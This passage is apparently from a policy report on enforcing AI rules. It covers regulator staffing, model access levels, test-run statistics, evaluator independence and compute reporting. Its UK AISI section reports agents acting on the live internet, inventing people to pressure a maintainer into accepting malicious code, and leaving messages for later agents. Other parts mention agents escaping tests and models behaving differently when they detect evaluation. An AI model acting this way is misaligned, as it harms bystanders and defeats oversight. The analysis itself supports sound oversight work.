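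This is only a rough measure of capacity, because a government can meet the deadline by naming an authority with two employees, or miss it despite having a good team. But other accounts from that spring also suggest that capacity was limited. According to *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026), Finland became the first member state with fully operational enforcement in January 2026. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) concluded in April that most member states still lacked the capacity to enforce the Act.

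These gaps do not directly weaken a case against OpenAI or Anthropic over their models, because only the Commission can enforce the rules on general-purpose models. They matter more for products such as recruitment software. The 2026 amendments postponed the rules for high-risk systems like these to December 2027, and for those built into regulated products to August 2028. This gives governments more time to hire, but they will be competing with the AI Office for the same few engineers.

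It is less clear how many people the American states have assigned to their AI laws. The agencies start with different skills. California's incident reports go to its Office of Emergency Services, which coordinates the response to wildfires and earthquakes and has had little reason to employ people who understand AI agents. New York's Department of Financial Services already employs examiners who know how to examine a company's records but not how to test a model.

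The states may need fewer engineers than the AI Office does. California's SB 53 doesn't give officials the right to test models, so the state mainly needs lawyers, plus a few technical people who can recognise an implausible incident report. In Illinois, independent auditors will do most of the technical work from 2028, but the state will still need someone who can judge whether an audit was done carefully.

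### How many people would be enough?

In December 2024 Voss called for more than 200 staff in the Office's compliance and safety units by the end of 2025. Seven months after that date, the units had 72. His main benchmark was the team that enforces the Digital Services Act, which Virkkunen had promised to expand to 200. Parity with another team is an understandable political demand, but it isn't based on an estimate of the workload. Supervising how a social network handles complaints is a different job from testing whether a model can break out of its test environment.

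The non-profit Pour Demain recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030, according to Christoph. He doesn't show how the figure was calculated, so it is hard to judge. Dagens PS's *EU blir världens AI-polis*, a Swedish news report from August 2026, says the work will probably require more than 150 people. The two units have 72 people, so reaching Pour Demain's figure would mean adding 88. The 38 proposed posts would cover less than half of that.

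Voss and Pour Demain both want tougher enforcement. Their numbers may still be right, but an estimate with a published method would be more useful.

### Scaling from other industries

Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024), in *Public vs Private Bodies*, offer such a method. They studied who audits companies in nine other fields, mostly in the United States, and how many government employees the work takes. They then scaled the staff numbers to the size of the AI industry:

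staff needed = (auditing staff in the other industry ÷ that industry's revenue) × AI revenue

They estimated that 1,207 employees of the US Food and Drug Administration did this kind of work for medical devices, an industry with revenue of about $184.6 billion. That is 6.54 employees per $1 billion. They put the revenue of the American AI industry at $25 billion, so the same ratio gives about 164 employees. Aviation's ratio of 28.92 gives about 723. They concluded that a country like the United States would need hundreds of auditing staff.

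The answer depends heavily on revenue. This table applies Stein and colleagues' ratios to their revenue figure of $25 billion and to two other illustrative amounts.

| Industry used for comparison | Auditing staff per $1 billion | Staff if AI revenue is $10 billion | Staff at $25 billion | Staff at $100 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical devices | 6.54 | 65 | 164 | 654 |
| Power-grid cybersecurity | 13.58 | 136 | 340 | 1,358 |
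| Aviation | 28.92 | 289 | 723 | 2,892 |
| Nuclear cybersecurity | 66.67 | 667 | 1,667 | 6,667 |

The medical-device ratio does not independently confirm Pour Demain's figure of 160 people, because its result changes with the dollar amount even when the regulator's work stays the same. It gives almost exactly 160 at $25 billion. At $10 billion it gives 65, fewer people than the AI Office's two units already have, and at $100 billion it gives nine times as many as they have.

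A company that doubles the price of its subscriptions doubles its revenue without adding a single model to test. The AI Office has to examine a model in the same way whether its developer earns €1 billion or €10 billion in Europe. A model can also be dangerous before it earns anything. The agents that escaped in the summer of 2026 did so during tests. A company that releases a model for free may earn almost nothing from it, and it is unclear whose revenue should count. Stein and colleagues acknowledge much of this, calling their figures a first, simplistic estimate and noting that the size of the industry does not necessarily match the demand for audits.

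The nuclear ratio is based on 36 employees and a market of $0.36 billion, which would make 100 employees per $1 billion, but the paper gives 66.67. Using 100 raises the estimate for a $25 billion market from 1,667 people to 2,500, above the paper's published range of 1,250 to 2,000.

The choice of market affects the estimate even more than the arithmetic does. The $0.36 billion is an estimate of what American nuclear plants spend on cybersecurity, not what they earn from electricity. If the plants sell $30 billion of electricity a year, dividing the same 36 people by that figure gives 1.2 per $1 billion, or 30 people for an AI industry of $25 billion, rather than 2,500. A fair comparison based on electricity sales would also have to count the inspectors who check reactors for things other than cybersecurity, which would raise the number again. A finance ministry can't use an estimate that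 varies this much with the denominator to decide how many posts to fund.

The ratios also describe how many people regulators employ, which may differ from how many they need. Stein and colleagues did not measure whether the audits in these industries worked. If an agency is understaffed, an AI regulator staffed at the same ratio would be understaffed too.

### Counting from the models up

The same paper contains a more promising approach. Stein and colleagues asked 11 experts from AI companies, regulators, universities and non-profits how many people it would take to audit one model or one major update. Looking one to three years ahead, and assuming that the risks are serious, the estimates came to between 10 and 100 people for a month for each of four kinds of test:

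- experts trying to draw out dangerous abilities, such as help with making weapons;
- tests of whether the model deceives people or can copy itself to other machines;
- studies of how people behave when they use the model;
- studies of its wider effects on society.

Together these take 40 to 400 person-months per model. Judging the evidence adds 3 to 20, for a total of 43 to 420. If developers released 12 major models and updates a year, a regulator that did all this work itself would need 43 to 420 full-time staff. With six releases, it would need about 22 to 210.

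These ranges are very wide, partly because adding up the lowest and highest figures for every task exaggerates the spread. The estimates also date from early 2024, when AI agents were less capable than they are now. Still, the number of models predicts the workload much better than revenue does, and a regulator can replace these estimates with figures from its own records after its first few evaluations.

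The estimate also depends heavily on who runs the tests. If developers or outside auditors ran them and the regulator only judged the results, 12 models a year would take 3 to 20 people. Stein and colleagues recommend that public bodies be directly involved in tests that concern critical risks and need deep access to the model, and that private auditors check company governance and security under public supervision. A regulator that relies on developers' tests needs far fewer staff, but it is less likely to discover that a developer tested the wrong thing.

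### The case for a small team

Only a few companies build the most advanced models, so perhaps a small team is enough to supervise them. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a non-profit that helped organise an open letter calling for active enforcement, told Soares that only about 35 people at the AI Office work on enforcement. She argued that they should concentrate on the few providers with the most capable models. She did not claim that the team was large enough, but her argument can be extended to support that conclusion.

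Stein and colleagues assume the industry has six such developers. If so, the 72 people in the compliance and safety units amount to 12 per developer. A dozen people who follow one company for years could get to know its models, staff and habits well. They don't have to test every model, because a company that can't predict which ones the Office will examine has a reason to prepare all of them properly. The Office can also call on outsiders, including a scientific panel of 60 experts, when it needs a rare skill for a few months.

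Staffing looks tighter once an evaluation begins. Stein and colleagues assume that some audits will need up to a dozen people to gather evidence about a single threat. The Commission's guidance names four systemic risks: help with biological attacks, loss of control, cyberattacks and large-scale manipulation. Examining one model for all four at once could take 48 people, 10 more than the whole safety unit has. Outside experts could fill the gap, but the Office's own staff would have to brief them, check their independence and defend their work in court.

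The 72 people also have to read the answers to the August copyright questions, follow up complaints and supervise the AI systems that the 2026 amendments added. Concentrating on a few developers delays some of this work. In the Dagens PS report, Laura Lazaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital-rights organisation, warned against spending all the Office's enforcement resources on cybersecurity and loss of control. She said the Office should not choose which risks to pursue based on headlines.

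The small-team argument is strongest for a case like the escaped agents, where the companies have already admitted that something went wrong and the Office can limit its questions to a few models and a few weeks. It is much weaker for violations that nobody has reported, because to find them the Office would have to test models without knowing what to look for, the work that takes the most engineers.

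## Can a regulator with access to a model prove a violation?

A regulator that can run a model can prove how the model behaves. Most legal duties, however, concern the developer's conduct, such as whether it assessed a risk, acted on what it found and told the authority the truth. A regulator usually needs the company's records as well as its model to prove a breach of those duties. The company's lawyers can also challenge the test results, because rare behaviour can take hundreds of runs to appear and a model may behave better when it detects that it is being tested.

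### What each kind of access can prove

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) describes three levels of access. Black-box access, the narrowest, lets an evaluator send a model questions and read the answers. Grey-box access adds a partial view of the model's inner workings, such as the probability it assigns to each possible next word. White-box access gives evaluators full access to the model and lets them retrain it. The paper treats information about the model and the time allowed separately from these levels. That seems right, since an evaluator may learn less from three days of full access than from two months of only asking questions.

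The table below sorts types of access by the breach each could help prove. Each row assumes the regulator also has the access in the rows above.

| Access | What the regulator can learn | Breach it could help prove | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queries only | Whether the model gives dangerous help or ignores its limits | A false statement in the model's documentation | What the company knew |
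| Written reasoning and logs | What an agent did, and when the company's systems recorded it | A late or incomplete incident report, or a misleading answer to a request | Who read the logs and what they decided |
| Weights and source code | Abilities that safeguards hide, and whether a promised safeguard exists | A poor risk assessment or a missing safeguard | Whether the company's judgement was reasonable at the time |
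| Staff and records | What the company knew, and who approved the release | Negligence, a skipped assessment or a broken safety framework | Little, if the records are complete |

A regulator can prove some violations by querying the model, without looking inside it. If a provider's documentation states that its model refuses to write software for attacking power grids, and an evaluator gets working code in 30 of 100 attempts, the statement is false.

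A refusal proves less, because the model may be unable to do the task or may be able to do it but decline. Charnock and colleagues note that evaluators can often tell which by reading the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering.

Logs are most useful after an incident. According to etailment, OpenAI's agents used RubyGems, a platform for software developers, to communicate before the break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI's logs could show when its systems recorded that traffic, and RubyGems' records could confirm it. To accuse a company of reporting an incident with undue delay, the Commission would compare a date like this with the date of the company's report.

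The Commission and California's attorney general would each find it easier to build a case with the other's powers. The Commission can demand access to a model but has no explicit power to interview its developer's staff. The attorney general can subpoena witnesses but cannot demand access to a model.

Deeper access also determines whether an auditor can catch a company that lies. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, describe four levels of audit:

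- a few weeks or months of testing one system, mostly through queries;
- several months with partial access to the model's internals, internal documents and staff interviews;
- a multi-year engagement with full access to every model;
- continuous checks designed to detect active deception.

They judged in January 2026 that the first level was achievable immediately, the second would be by the middle of the year, and the last two were not yet feasible. Audits at the first two levels can catch honest mistakes but are less likely to catch fraud, and the companies a regulator most needs to catch are those that hide things.

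One technique at the second level is suited to prosecution. Auditors rerun a sample of the company's own tests to check whether it ran them as described. If the results don't match and the company can't explain why, the regulator may have proof of a false statement without having to show that the model is dangerous.

### A dangerous model and a broken duty

Suppose a developer finds in testing that its agent sometimes attacks outside computers. It adds safeguards, measures the remaining risk and records why it considers that risk acceptable, but the agent still attacks an outside computer. A second developer never tested for this, and its agent does the same thing. An evaluator would see identical behaviour in both models, but the case against the second developer is much stronger. A third developer has a harmless model but broke the law by skipping a required risk assessment, which no test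 of the model would reveal.

Martino Lena (2026) argues in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* that the Office cannot see the decisions behind a safety claim. A company decides what counts as "safe", which test result is conclusive and when to stop testing, and nobody requires it to disclose these as decisions. Lena proposes a public taxonomy that would make the choices visible without telling companies what to choose. This would give investigators a list of things to ask for, though they would still have to check whether the company had described its choices honestly.

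If a company recorded such a decision, the Commission can request the documents even without a taxonomy. Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025), in *Can AI be Auditable?*, list incomplete documentation and poor logging among the main obstacles to audits, partly because developers in a fast-moving industry tend to regard record-keeping as optional. The AI Act makes some documents compulsory, so a gap in those can be a violation in itself, but no rule requires an engineer to explain in writing why 50 tests seemed like enough.

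### How many runs does it take?

Whether 50 tests are enough depends on how rare the behaviour is. If a behaviour occurs in a share *p* of runs, and the runs are independent of each other, then the chance of seeing it at least once in *n* runs is:

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If a behaviour occurs in 1% of runs, an evaluator has about a 40% chance of seeing it at least once in 50 runs and a 63% chance in 100. Reaching 95% takes 299 runs. The table shows how quickly the number of runs needed grows for rarer behaviour. The last column assumes, for illustration, that each run takes ten hours and the evaluator can do 20 at once.

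| Share of runs with the behaviour | Runs for a 95% chance of seeing it once | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | Less than a day |
| 1% | 299 | About 6 days |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | About 9 weeks |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | About 20 months |

Outside evaluators rarely get nine weeks. UK AISI and Apollo Research, a private evaluation organisation, had less than a week to evaluate Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, according to Charnock and colleagues. On the assumptions above, that is just enough time to find a 1% behaviour but far too little to find a 0.1% behaviour. Charnock and colleagues add that if evaluators have to use the public version of a model, query limits may prevent them from getting statistically significant results.

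Three hundred runs without an occurrence don't show that the behaviour never happens. If the true rate were 1%, a clean series of 300 would still turn up about 5% of the time. All the evaluator can say with 95% confidence is that the rate is below roughly 1%. (A quick rule is to divide three by the number of clean runs.)

An agent that misbehaves in less than 1% of runs can still do a lot of harm. One that misbehaves in 0.1% of runs would pass a 300-run test about 74% of the time. If customers then ran it a million times a year, it would misbehave about 1,000 times a year.

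A regulator can prove that a model is dangerous more easily than a developer can prove that it is safe, because one well-documented occurrence refutes a claim that something cannot happen. The regulator can also use probability to show that a developer stopped testing too early. If a model misbehaves in 1% of runs, a developer that stops after 50 runs has about a 60% chance of missing the behaviour. If the developer's records show that engineers asked for 300 runs and a manager refused, the regulator has evidence of negligence that it could not have obtained from the model.

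### UK AISI's 122 runs

In July 2026, UK AISI accidentally produced the kind of result a regulator might want to use. It was testing seven models on two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where an agent has to solve a hacking task. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet across 10 of the 122 runs. In the most serious case, an agent running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to pressure the project's maintainer into approving it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

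Ten of 122 is about 8%, with a 95% interval (the range of true rates that fit this count reasonably well) of roughly 4.5% to 14%. But 8% doesn't describe any particular model, because the institute's figures imply that nine of the ten runs involved Mythos 5.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% | 11% to 35% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% | 0.5% to 15% |
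| Five other models together | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0% to 8% |
| All seven | 122 | 10 | 8% | 4.5% to 14% |

The true uncertainty is larger than these intervals show, because they were calculated as if the runs were independent. One agent left public messages on GitHub, a platform for sharing code, with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. If the 122 runs carried only as much information as 61 independent ones, the overall interval would be about 3.5% to 18%.

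The test conditions matter even more than the count. UK AISI had deliberately given the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, the filters that normally block dangerous behaviour. Nobody had told the agents not to use the internet against outsiders. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions made the task appear unsolvable within the agent's limits. Some agents misbehaved even with correct instructions, so the mistake explains only part of the result.

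A regulator could not use this result by itself to show that Anthropic or OpenAI broke the law. Neither company sells its model in the configuration that UK AISI tested, so the 8% is not an estimate of what customers would experience. The testers had opened the internet connection and turned off the filters, and a developer could reply that its safety plan relied on those filters. The count also does not show which risks either company had assessed beforehand. And AISI could not establish when the agents understood that they were acting in the real world.

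The result would be more useful against a specific claim. Suppose a developer had documented a rate below 1% under the same conditions. If the runs were independent and the true rate were 1%, a series of 122 runs would produce ten or more occurrences only about once in two million tries. The runs were not independent, which weakens that figure, but the claim would still be very hard to defend.

It could also be useful as a warning. Both companies know about the incident because the institute has been investigating it with them. If either company's next risk assessment omits it, a regulator could cite the omission as evidence of negligence.

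### How a test result can fail in court

UK AISI was uncertain what the agents believed, a problem that can affect other evaluations too. A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in ordinary use, so the evaluator will underestimate the danger. Or it may behave worse, because it thinks the people it is deceiving are fictional. The institute calls its evidence on this point mixed.

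As a rough illustration, suppose a model misbehaves in 5% of real tasks, recognises 80% of tests and always behaves well in the tests it recognises. It will misbehave in only 1% of test runs, and the number of runs needed to catch it rises from 59 to 299. If it recognises every test, extra runs don't help at all. Evaluators can then look for signs of recognition in the model's reasoning or internals, or compare the test with logs of real use. A regulator therefore has good reason to ask for logs before it asks for more queries.

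An evaluator can also miss some of what a model can do. Charnock and colleagues warn that the safeguards on a public version can hide a model's abilities, and they want outsiders to be able to test versions without those safeguards. UK AISI turned the filters off for the same reason. But the more safeguards an evaluator removes, the less the tested model resembles the product, and the easier it is for the company to call the test unrealistic. A regulator would be wise to test a version without safeguards to measure what the model can do, and the public version to measure what the safeguards prevent.

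The regulator may also have tested the wrong system. A developer can add a tool, loosen a filter or send some users' questions to a different model without changing the model's name. Brundage and colleagues call this configuration drift and warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks. They add that companies keep many versions at once, including internal research models that may be less restricted than the public product. An audit could correctly find that the flagship product is safe and miss a riskier model used only by the company's own engineers. Auditors can compare statistical signatures to check that the audited model matches the deployed one.

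Moving an AI system to a new setting can affect its performance as much as updating it. Gardhouse and colleagues describe how Anthropic had its model Claude run a small office vending machine. After Anthropic improved the system, it did much better in the company's own offices. At the *Wall Street Journal*'s headquarters, the same system lost more than $1,000 and gave away a PlayStation 5. Anthropic could have reported the first result honestly and still disappointed a customer who relied on it.

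Test results can also be hard to repeat. UK AISI could not repeat its runs exactly, because they involved live websites and a real maintainer who has now seen the trick. It also worked with GitHub to remove what the agents had left behind, which was responsible but would leave a second investigator with less to examine. An authority that expects an appeal has to copy the messages, accounts and network records before anyone cleans up.

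### Who should run the tests?

The authority's own staff are the obvious choice to gather evidence that has to hold up in court, because they have no commercial tie to the company and can use legal powers if the company resists. But the AI Office has too few staff to run every test itself.

Stein and colleagues want public bodies involved in the most critical tests but would leave query-only tests to private evaluators. They found that American public bodies are heavily involved in designing aviation audits and in gathering and judging the evidence. For radio devices, private auditors gather and judge the evidence, and public bodies only check the auditors. By their criteria, frontier AI looks more like aviation, because its risks are uncertain and potentially severe and the information is sensitive.

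The Office can get help from experts whom the Commission appoints, from the scientific panel or elsewhere. These experts work for the Commission and have the access that its decision specifies. An evaluator hired by the provider is in a much weaker position, because the provider decides what to show. The code of practice asks for "appropriate" access for these evaluators but, as Charnock and colleagues point out, doesn't define what that means in practice. They think query-only access might satisfy the code's lowest standard, so a provider could comply while showing an evaluator very little.

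The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says developers may bring in outside assessors at the times and depths most likely to produce useful results. Although this is a sensible way to improve a product, it is poorly suited to finding violations because the company can decide that a particular month or model isn't worth examining.

Payment adds to the problem, because an auditor who hopes for next year's contract has a reason to be lenient. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors disclose their financial ties, work under standard terms so that companies can't shop for a lenient auditor, and wait before moving between auditing and industry. They also call for urgent work on payment methods that would make auditors less dependent on the companies they examine. Several contributors to the paper work for organisations that evaluate models, so they stand to gain from a larger market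 for audits, but their proposals would also restrict their own employers.

The Commission has begun to set its own criteria for evaluators. At a workshop on 15 July 2026, it presented experts from 19 organisations with a plan to score evaluators on qualification and independence. According to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, an evaluator should have expertise in the relevant risk and be free from the provider's managerial, financial or operational influence. The workshop report, published on 21 October, sets out the AI Office's current views, which may change. The criteria apply to evaluators who help providers comply, and are separate from the Commission's rules for experts it appoints itself. A good score would make an evaluator's report more credible, but it would not give the evaluator power to demand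 anything from a company.

### Evaluators inside the laboratory

In September 2026 Anthropic committed to admitting embedded evaluators, and OpenAI pledged to do the same (ANI, *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development*, 2026). The European Commission's *Call for participants* defines embedded evaluation as giving qualified outsiders employee-like access to a provider's models, systems, staff and documents over an extended period.

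This could solve much of the problem Martino Lena describes. An evaluator who is present when a team decides to stop testing can ask why, and can later compare the answer with what the company tells the public. The evaluator can also see models that the company never releases, which matters for cases like the agents that escaped during internal tests.

The arrangement has weaknesses as a source of evidence. A company that admits evaluators voluntarily can restrict or end their access. Confidentiality agreements may stop them from publishing what they find. Evaluators who work closely with a company's engineers for a year may also become reluctant to accuse them of wrongdoing.

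The AI Office is still working out the terms for embedded evaluators. On 27 November it published its call for a January 2027 workshop, with questions about how long evaluators should stay, who settles access disputes, and when a provider may redact or delay a report. It also raised cooling-off periods and rotating individual evaluators, which would help keep them from growing too close to the company's staff. The most important question for enforcement is whether an embedded evaluator may give evidence to the AI Office without the company's consent. That question is not on the published list of topics, though the list is not exhaustive.

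Martino Lena notes that Hungary has proposed placing EU safety teams inside frontier laboratories. Officials would have a clearer duty to report a violation than private guests would, but they would need a legal basis for staying, and the Commission would need many more staff.

### The Commission's own test environments

An authority that doesn't want to work inside a company's laboratory can test the model in its own environment, like those the Commission is building.

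*Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) explains why neither developers nor evaluators like to test on the other's machines. The developer wants to keep information such as the model's design private, but the evaluator needs some of it. The evaluator wants to keep its test questions private, because a developer that sees them can train the next model to pass them. The paper calls this a mutual privacy problem.

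The Commission could keep its questions secret by running the model in its own environment, but the developer would then have to send the weights to Brussels, creating another place where they could be stolen. If the weights stay with the developer, the Commission has to send its questions to the developer's machines and trust that nobody there is monitoring them. Its power to order the developer to turn off logging would help if it could check that the developer had complied.

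Secure enclaves are a possible compromise. An evaluator can test a model inside these protected areas of a computer without either side seeing the other's secrets. Charnock and colleagues report that enclaves still need all parties to be online at the same time, and that such tools must handle large computations more efficiently before evaluators can rely on them at scale.

Most of these difficulties don't arise with open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. *EU Agencies Test Chinese Open-Weight AI Models* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reported in October that EU agencies were evaluating such models on secure infrastructure. The agencies can keep an exact copy for as long as they like, and the developer can't watch or alter the test. They won't learn anything about the developer's decisions from these tests, but their staff will get practice in evaluating models.

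Access to closed models used to depend largely on developers' goodwill. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, was able to test OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra within about a week of its release, according to The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*. For Anthropic's Mythos, it waited five months from the original announcement, including more than three months after the company had agreed in principle. The Commission can now order access under Article 92 and set a deadline.

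ENISA and the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's scientific service, will also build a secure platform with simulated environments for testing AI in cybersecurity, according to a European Commission press release. The platform is meant to help organisations in critical sectors such as finance, not to investigate providers, but the engineers who build it will learn things that an enforcement team could use.

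The Commission will also have to contain the models it tests. UK AISI's agents reached real people from a government system, and the institute noticed only when its general security monitoring flagged unusual traffic. AISI is now adding tighter network controls, live monitoring and checks that agents can solve each task by the intended route. If a model attacked a bystander during a regulator's test, the regulator would have trouble using the result to prove somebody else's negligence. It could cut the test off from the internet entirely, but a sealed simulation is less realistic, and a capable model may more easily recognise it as a test.

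## What can compute reports prove?

A compute report can prove that a law applies to a developer, and a false, late or missing report can itself be a violation. But the reported total is hard to check, because it depends on what the company counts as training. The United States collected compute reports in 2024 and cancelled the underlying order in January 2025, but the EU still requires them.

### The American scheme

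On 30 October 2023 President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which told the Commerce Department to require two kinds of report. Companies developing the most capable models, or intending to, had to describe their training plans, how they protected the models' weights, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers look for dangerous behaviour. Owners of large computing clusters (groups of machines that can work together on one job) had to report each cluster's location and computing power.

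The department began with a mandatory survey, which its export-control agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), sent on 26 January 2024 to companies it had identified as building or planning such models. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo said companies would have to report "every time they train a new large language model", according to Stanford Emerging Technology Review's *OpenAI and Other Tech Giants Will Have to Warn US Government*. The survey was more limited than that, and BIS later described it as a pilot in *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024).

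Companies reported their red-team results, plans to train powerful models and large computing clusters to the US Department of Commerce, according to the department's *Commerce Marks One-Year Anniversary of Historic Biden-Harris Administration Executive Order on AI* (2024). The statement does not give the number of companies or describe any check of their answers. The law firm WSGR noted that the respondents included major developers and companies that supply computing power.

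In September 2024 BIS proposed making the reports regular. Under the proposal, published in the Federal Register (2024), a company would email BIS every quarter if it was doing either of these things or planned to within six months:

- carrying out a training run of more than 10^26 operations;
- acquiring or developing a cluster that could in theory perform more than 10^20 operations a second, with links between machines faster than 300 gigabits a second.

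BIS would then send questions about security, ownership of the weights and red-team results, and the company would have 30 days to answer. If an answer was incomplete, the company would have 14 days to send a new one. A company with nothing new to report would have to confirm this for seven consecutive quarters before it could stop filing. BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, and that new respondents would together spend 5,000 hours a year on the reports.

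The proposal let BIS check whether an answer was complete but set out no procedure for checking whether it was true. The statute behind it allows the government to inspect records and premises, so BIS could perhaps have verified answers anyway. Without an inspection, BIS would have caught a complete but false answer only if somebody noticed a contradiction.

President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, according to a note in the U.S. Code. AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in a database of AI laws, listed the proposal as not enacted in November 2024, and as far as public records show, no final rule followed. It is unclear whether BIS formally withdrew the proposal.

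### The EU's duty to notify

The AI Act presumes that a model above the 10^25 FLOP threshold carries systemic risk. A provider can argue that its model is an exception when it notifies the Commission. If the provider doesn't notify the Commission, the Commission can classify the model on its own initiative.

In *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, Caputo (2025) expected the compute threshold to matter more in practice than the word "presumption" suggests. The Act also lets the Commission classify a model by its capabilities, but someone first has to decide which models to examine, and the threshold gives a busy office a starting point.

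The public can't easily check which models have crossed the threshold. Digital Magazin's *GPAI Sicherheitsstandards* reports that the Austrian regulator RTR put Meta's open-weight model Llama 3 405B at about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. It adds that companies have not officially published exact totals for models of the GPT-4 and Gemini class, so the figures available for those models are estimates.

| | BIS proposal | EU AI Act |
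|---|---|---|
| Model threshold | More than 10^26 operations in a training run | More than 10^25 FLOP in total training |
| Cluster threshold | More than 10^20 operations a second | None |
| When the company reports | Every quarter, including plans for the next six months | Within two weeks of crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will |
| What follows | Questions about security and testing | A presumption of systemic risk, with extra safety duties |
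| Status in early December 2026 | No final rule known; underlying order revoked | In force |

### Chips, days and definitions

How long a developer takes to reach a threshold depends on how many chips it has, how fast they are and how much of their capacity it uses:

days = threshold ÷ (chips × operations per second × utilisation × 86,400)

Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, can perform about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers. Utilisation is the share of that maximum that goes into useful training work, and 40% is a reasonable assumption for a large run. At that rate, a developer with 20,000 chips would reach 10^25 operations in about 15 days and 10^26 in about 146 days.

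| H100 chips | Days to 10^25 | Days to 10^26 | Above the BIS cluster threshold at 16-bit? | At 8-bit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 15 | 146 | No | No |
| 60,000 | 5 | 49 | No | Yes |
| 110,000 | 3 | 27 | Yes | Yes |

The last two columns differ because chips can calculate with 16-bit numbers or with 8-bit numbers, which are less precise but about twice as fast to process. The cluster threshold of 10^20 operations a second equals about 101,000 H100s at 16-bit precision and about 51,000 at 8-bit. BIS specified that multiplying two numbers and adding a third counts as two operations. It also told companies to ignore sparsity, a shortcut that skips zeros and can double a chip's advertised speed. But it didn't name a number format, so the owner of 60,000 H100s could have argued either that it had to report or that it didn't.

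The proposal refers to a cluster's maximum speed "for AI training", which might mean its speed in the number format that the owner trains in. Two companies with identical clusters could then have different duties if they trained in different formats. Faster chips also reduce the number of chips needed to meet the threshold. Nvidia's later B200 performs about 2.25 × 10^15 16-bit operations a second, so about 44,000 would be enough.

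A report can also arrive late. Suppose an EU provider with 110,000 H100s waited until its model crossed 10^25 FLOP and then took the full two weeks to notify the Commission. The Commission would hear about the model on day 17 of training, when its training compute had already passed 6 × 10^25 FLOP. To prevent this, the Act starts the two weeks when the provider learns that its model will cross the threshold, but an investigator would need the company's planning documents to prove when that was.

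Quarterly reports could have arrived even later. If a company decided on 20 April to start a run with 110,000 chips on 1 May, the run would pass 10^26 operations in late May, seven weeks before the company's next notice was due on 15 July. Most developers plan further ahead, so BIS would usually have heard about a run months before it began.

### Checking a reported total

Suppose a developer rents 10,000 H100s from a cloud company for 37.5 days. It tells the Commission that training its model took 8 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the threshold, and sends no notice. How could the Commission check?

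The Commission could start with chip sales. If the seller's records show that the cloud company owns at least 10,000 H100s, the Commission can calculate that 10,000 of them running at full speed for 37.5 days would perform 3.2 × 10^25 operations. That is the maximum for those chips, so it shows only that the developer could have crossed the threshold. Sales records don't show who used the chips. They also miss chips that a company designs for itself, as Google does, and chips that someone has resold or smuggled, a problem BIS has faced in export control.

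Electricity use shows whether the machines were busy. Assuming each chip draws about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of cooling and other equipment, 10,000 chips draw about 14 megawatts. A meter reading at that level for five weeks would rule out that the chips stood idle. But the meter measures the whole site, which may serve dozens of customers, and an investigator can't tell from it whether the machines were training a model or answering users' questions.

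The cloud company's records are better because they connect a customer to a number of chips and hours. They would show that the developer rented 9 million chip-hours, which at 40% utilisation comes to about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, above the threshold. The developer could reply that its run was inefficient, since 25% utilisation would give its figure of 8 × 10^24. An inexperienced team could plausibly get only 25%, so the regulator would probably not win the case on these records alone.

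The developer's own records allow a calculation that doesn't depend on utilisation:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Parameters are the model's weights, and tokens are the pieces of words in its training data. Processing a token takes about two operations per parameter, and calculating how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. If a model uses only part of its network for each token, the formula counts only the parameters in that part. The formula works well for Llama 3 405B. Meta said it trained the model's 405 billion parameters on about 15.6 trillion tokens, which gives 3.8 × 10^25 operations, the same as the Austrian regulator's estimate.

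The Commission can request records of the parameter count and training tokens under Article 91. Suppose they show that the company trained 150 billion parameters on 14 trillion tokens. The formula gives 1.26 × 10^25 FLOP, which matches the cloud bill at 39% utilisation. Both the records and the bill would then contradict the company's figure of 8 × 10^24 FLOP. The Commission could accuse the company of failing to notify and, if the company gave that figure in reply to a formal request, of giving a false answer.

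A careful liar would change the documents too. An evaluator with access to a finished model's weights can count its parameters, but it is harder to work out how much data the model was trained on. Investigators would want the logs that training software writes automatically, which give a time and a token count for each step, and the copies of the model that engineers save during training. Faking months of these records to match the cloud bills would be a lot of work.

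Finding a run that the developer left out entirely is harder still. The investigator has to compare the company's total computing capacity with the computing it reported. A company with 20,000 H100s can perform about 2.5 × 10^26 operations in a year at 40% utilisation. If it reports a single run of 10^26, the investigator has to account for the other 1.5 × 10^26. The company may well have used all of it to serve customers, but the investigator can't confirm this without data on inference (running a trained model), and neither the BIS proposal nor the EU notification covers inference.

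### Customer checks by cloud companies

Banks have to verify who their customers are and report suspicious transactions. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) describes a proposal by Egan and Heim to put similar duties on companies that rent out computing power for advanced AI. In a later paper, Heim and colleagues listed four jobs these companies could do: keep computing power secure, keep records, verify what customers do and help enforce the rules.

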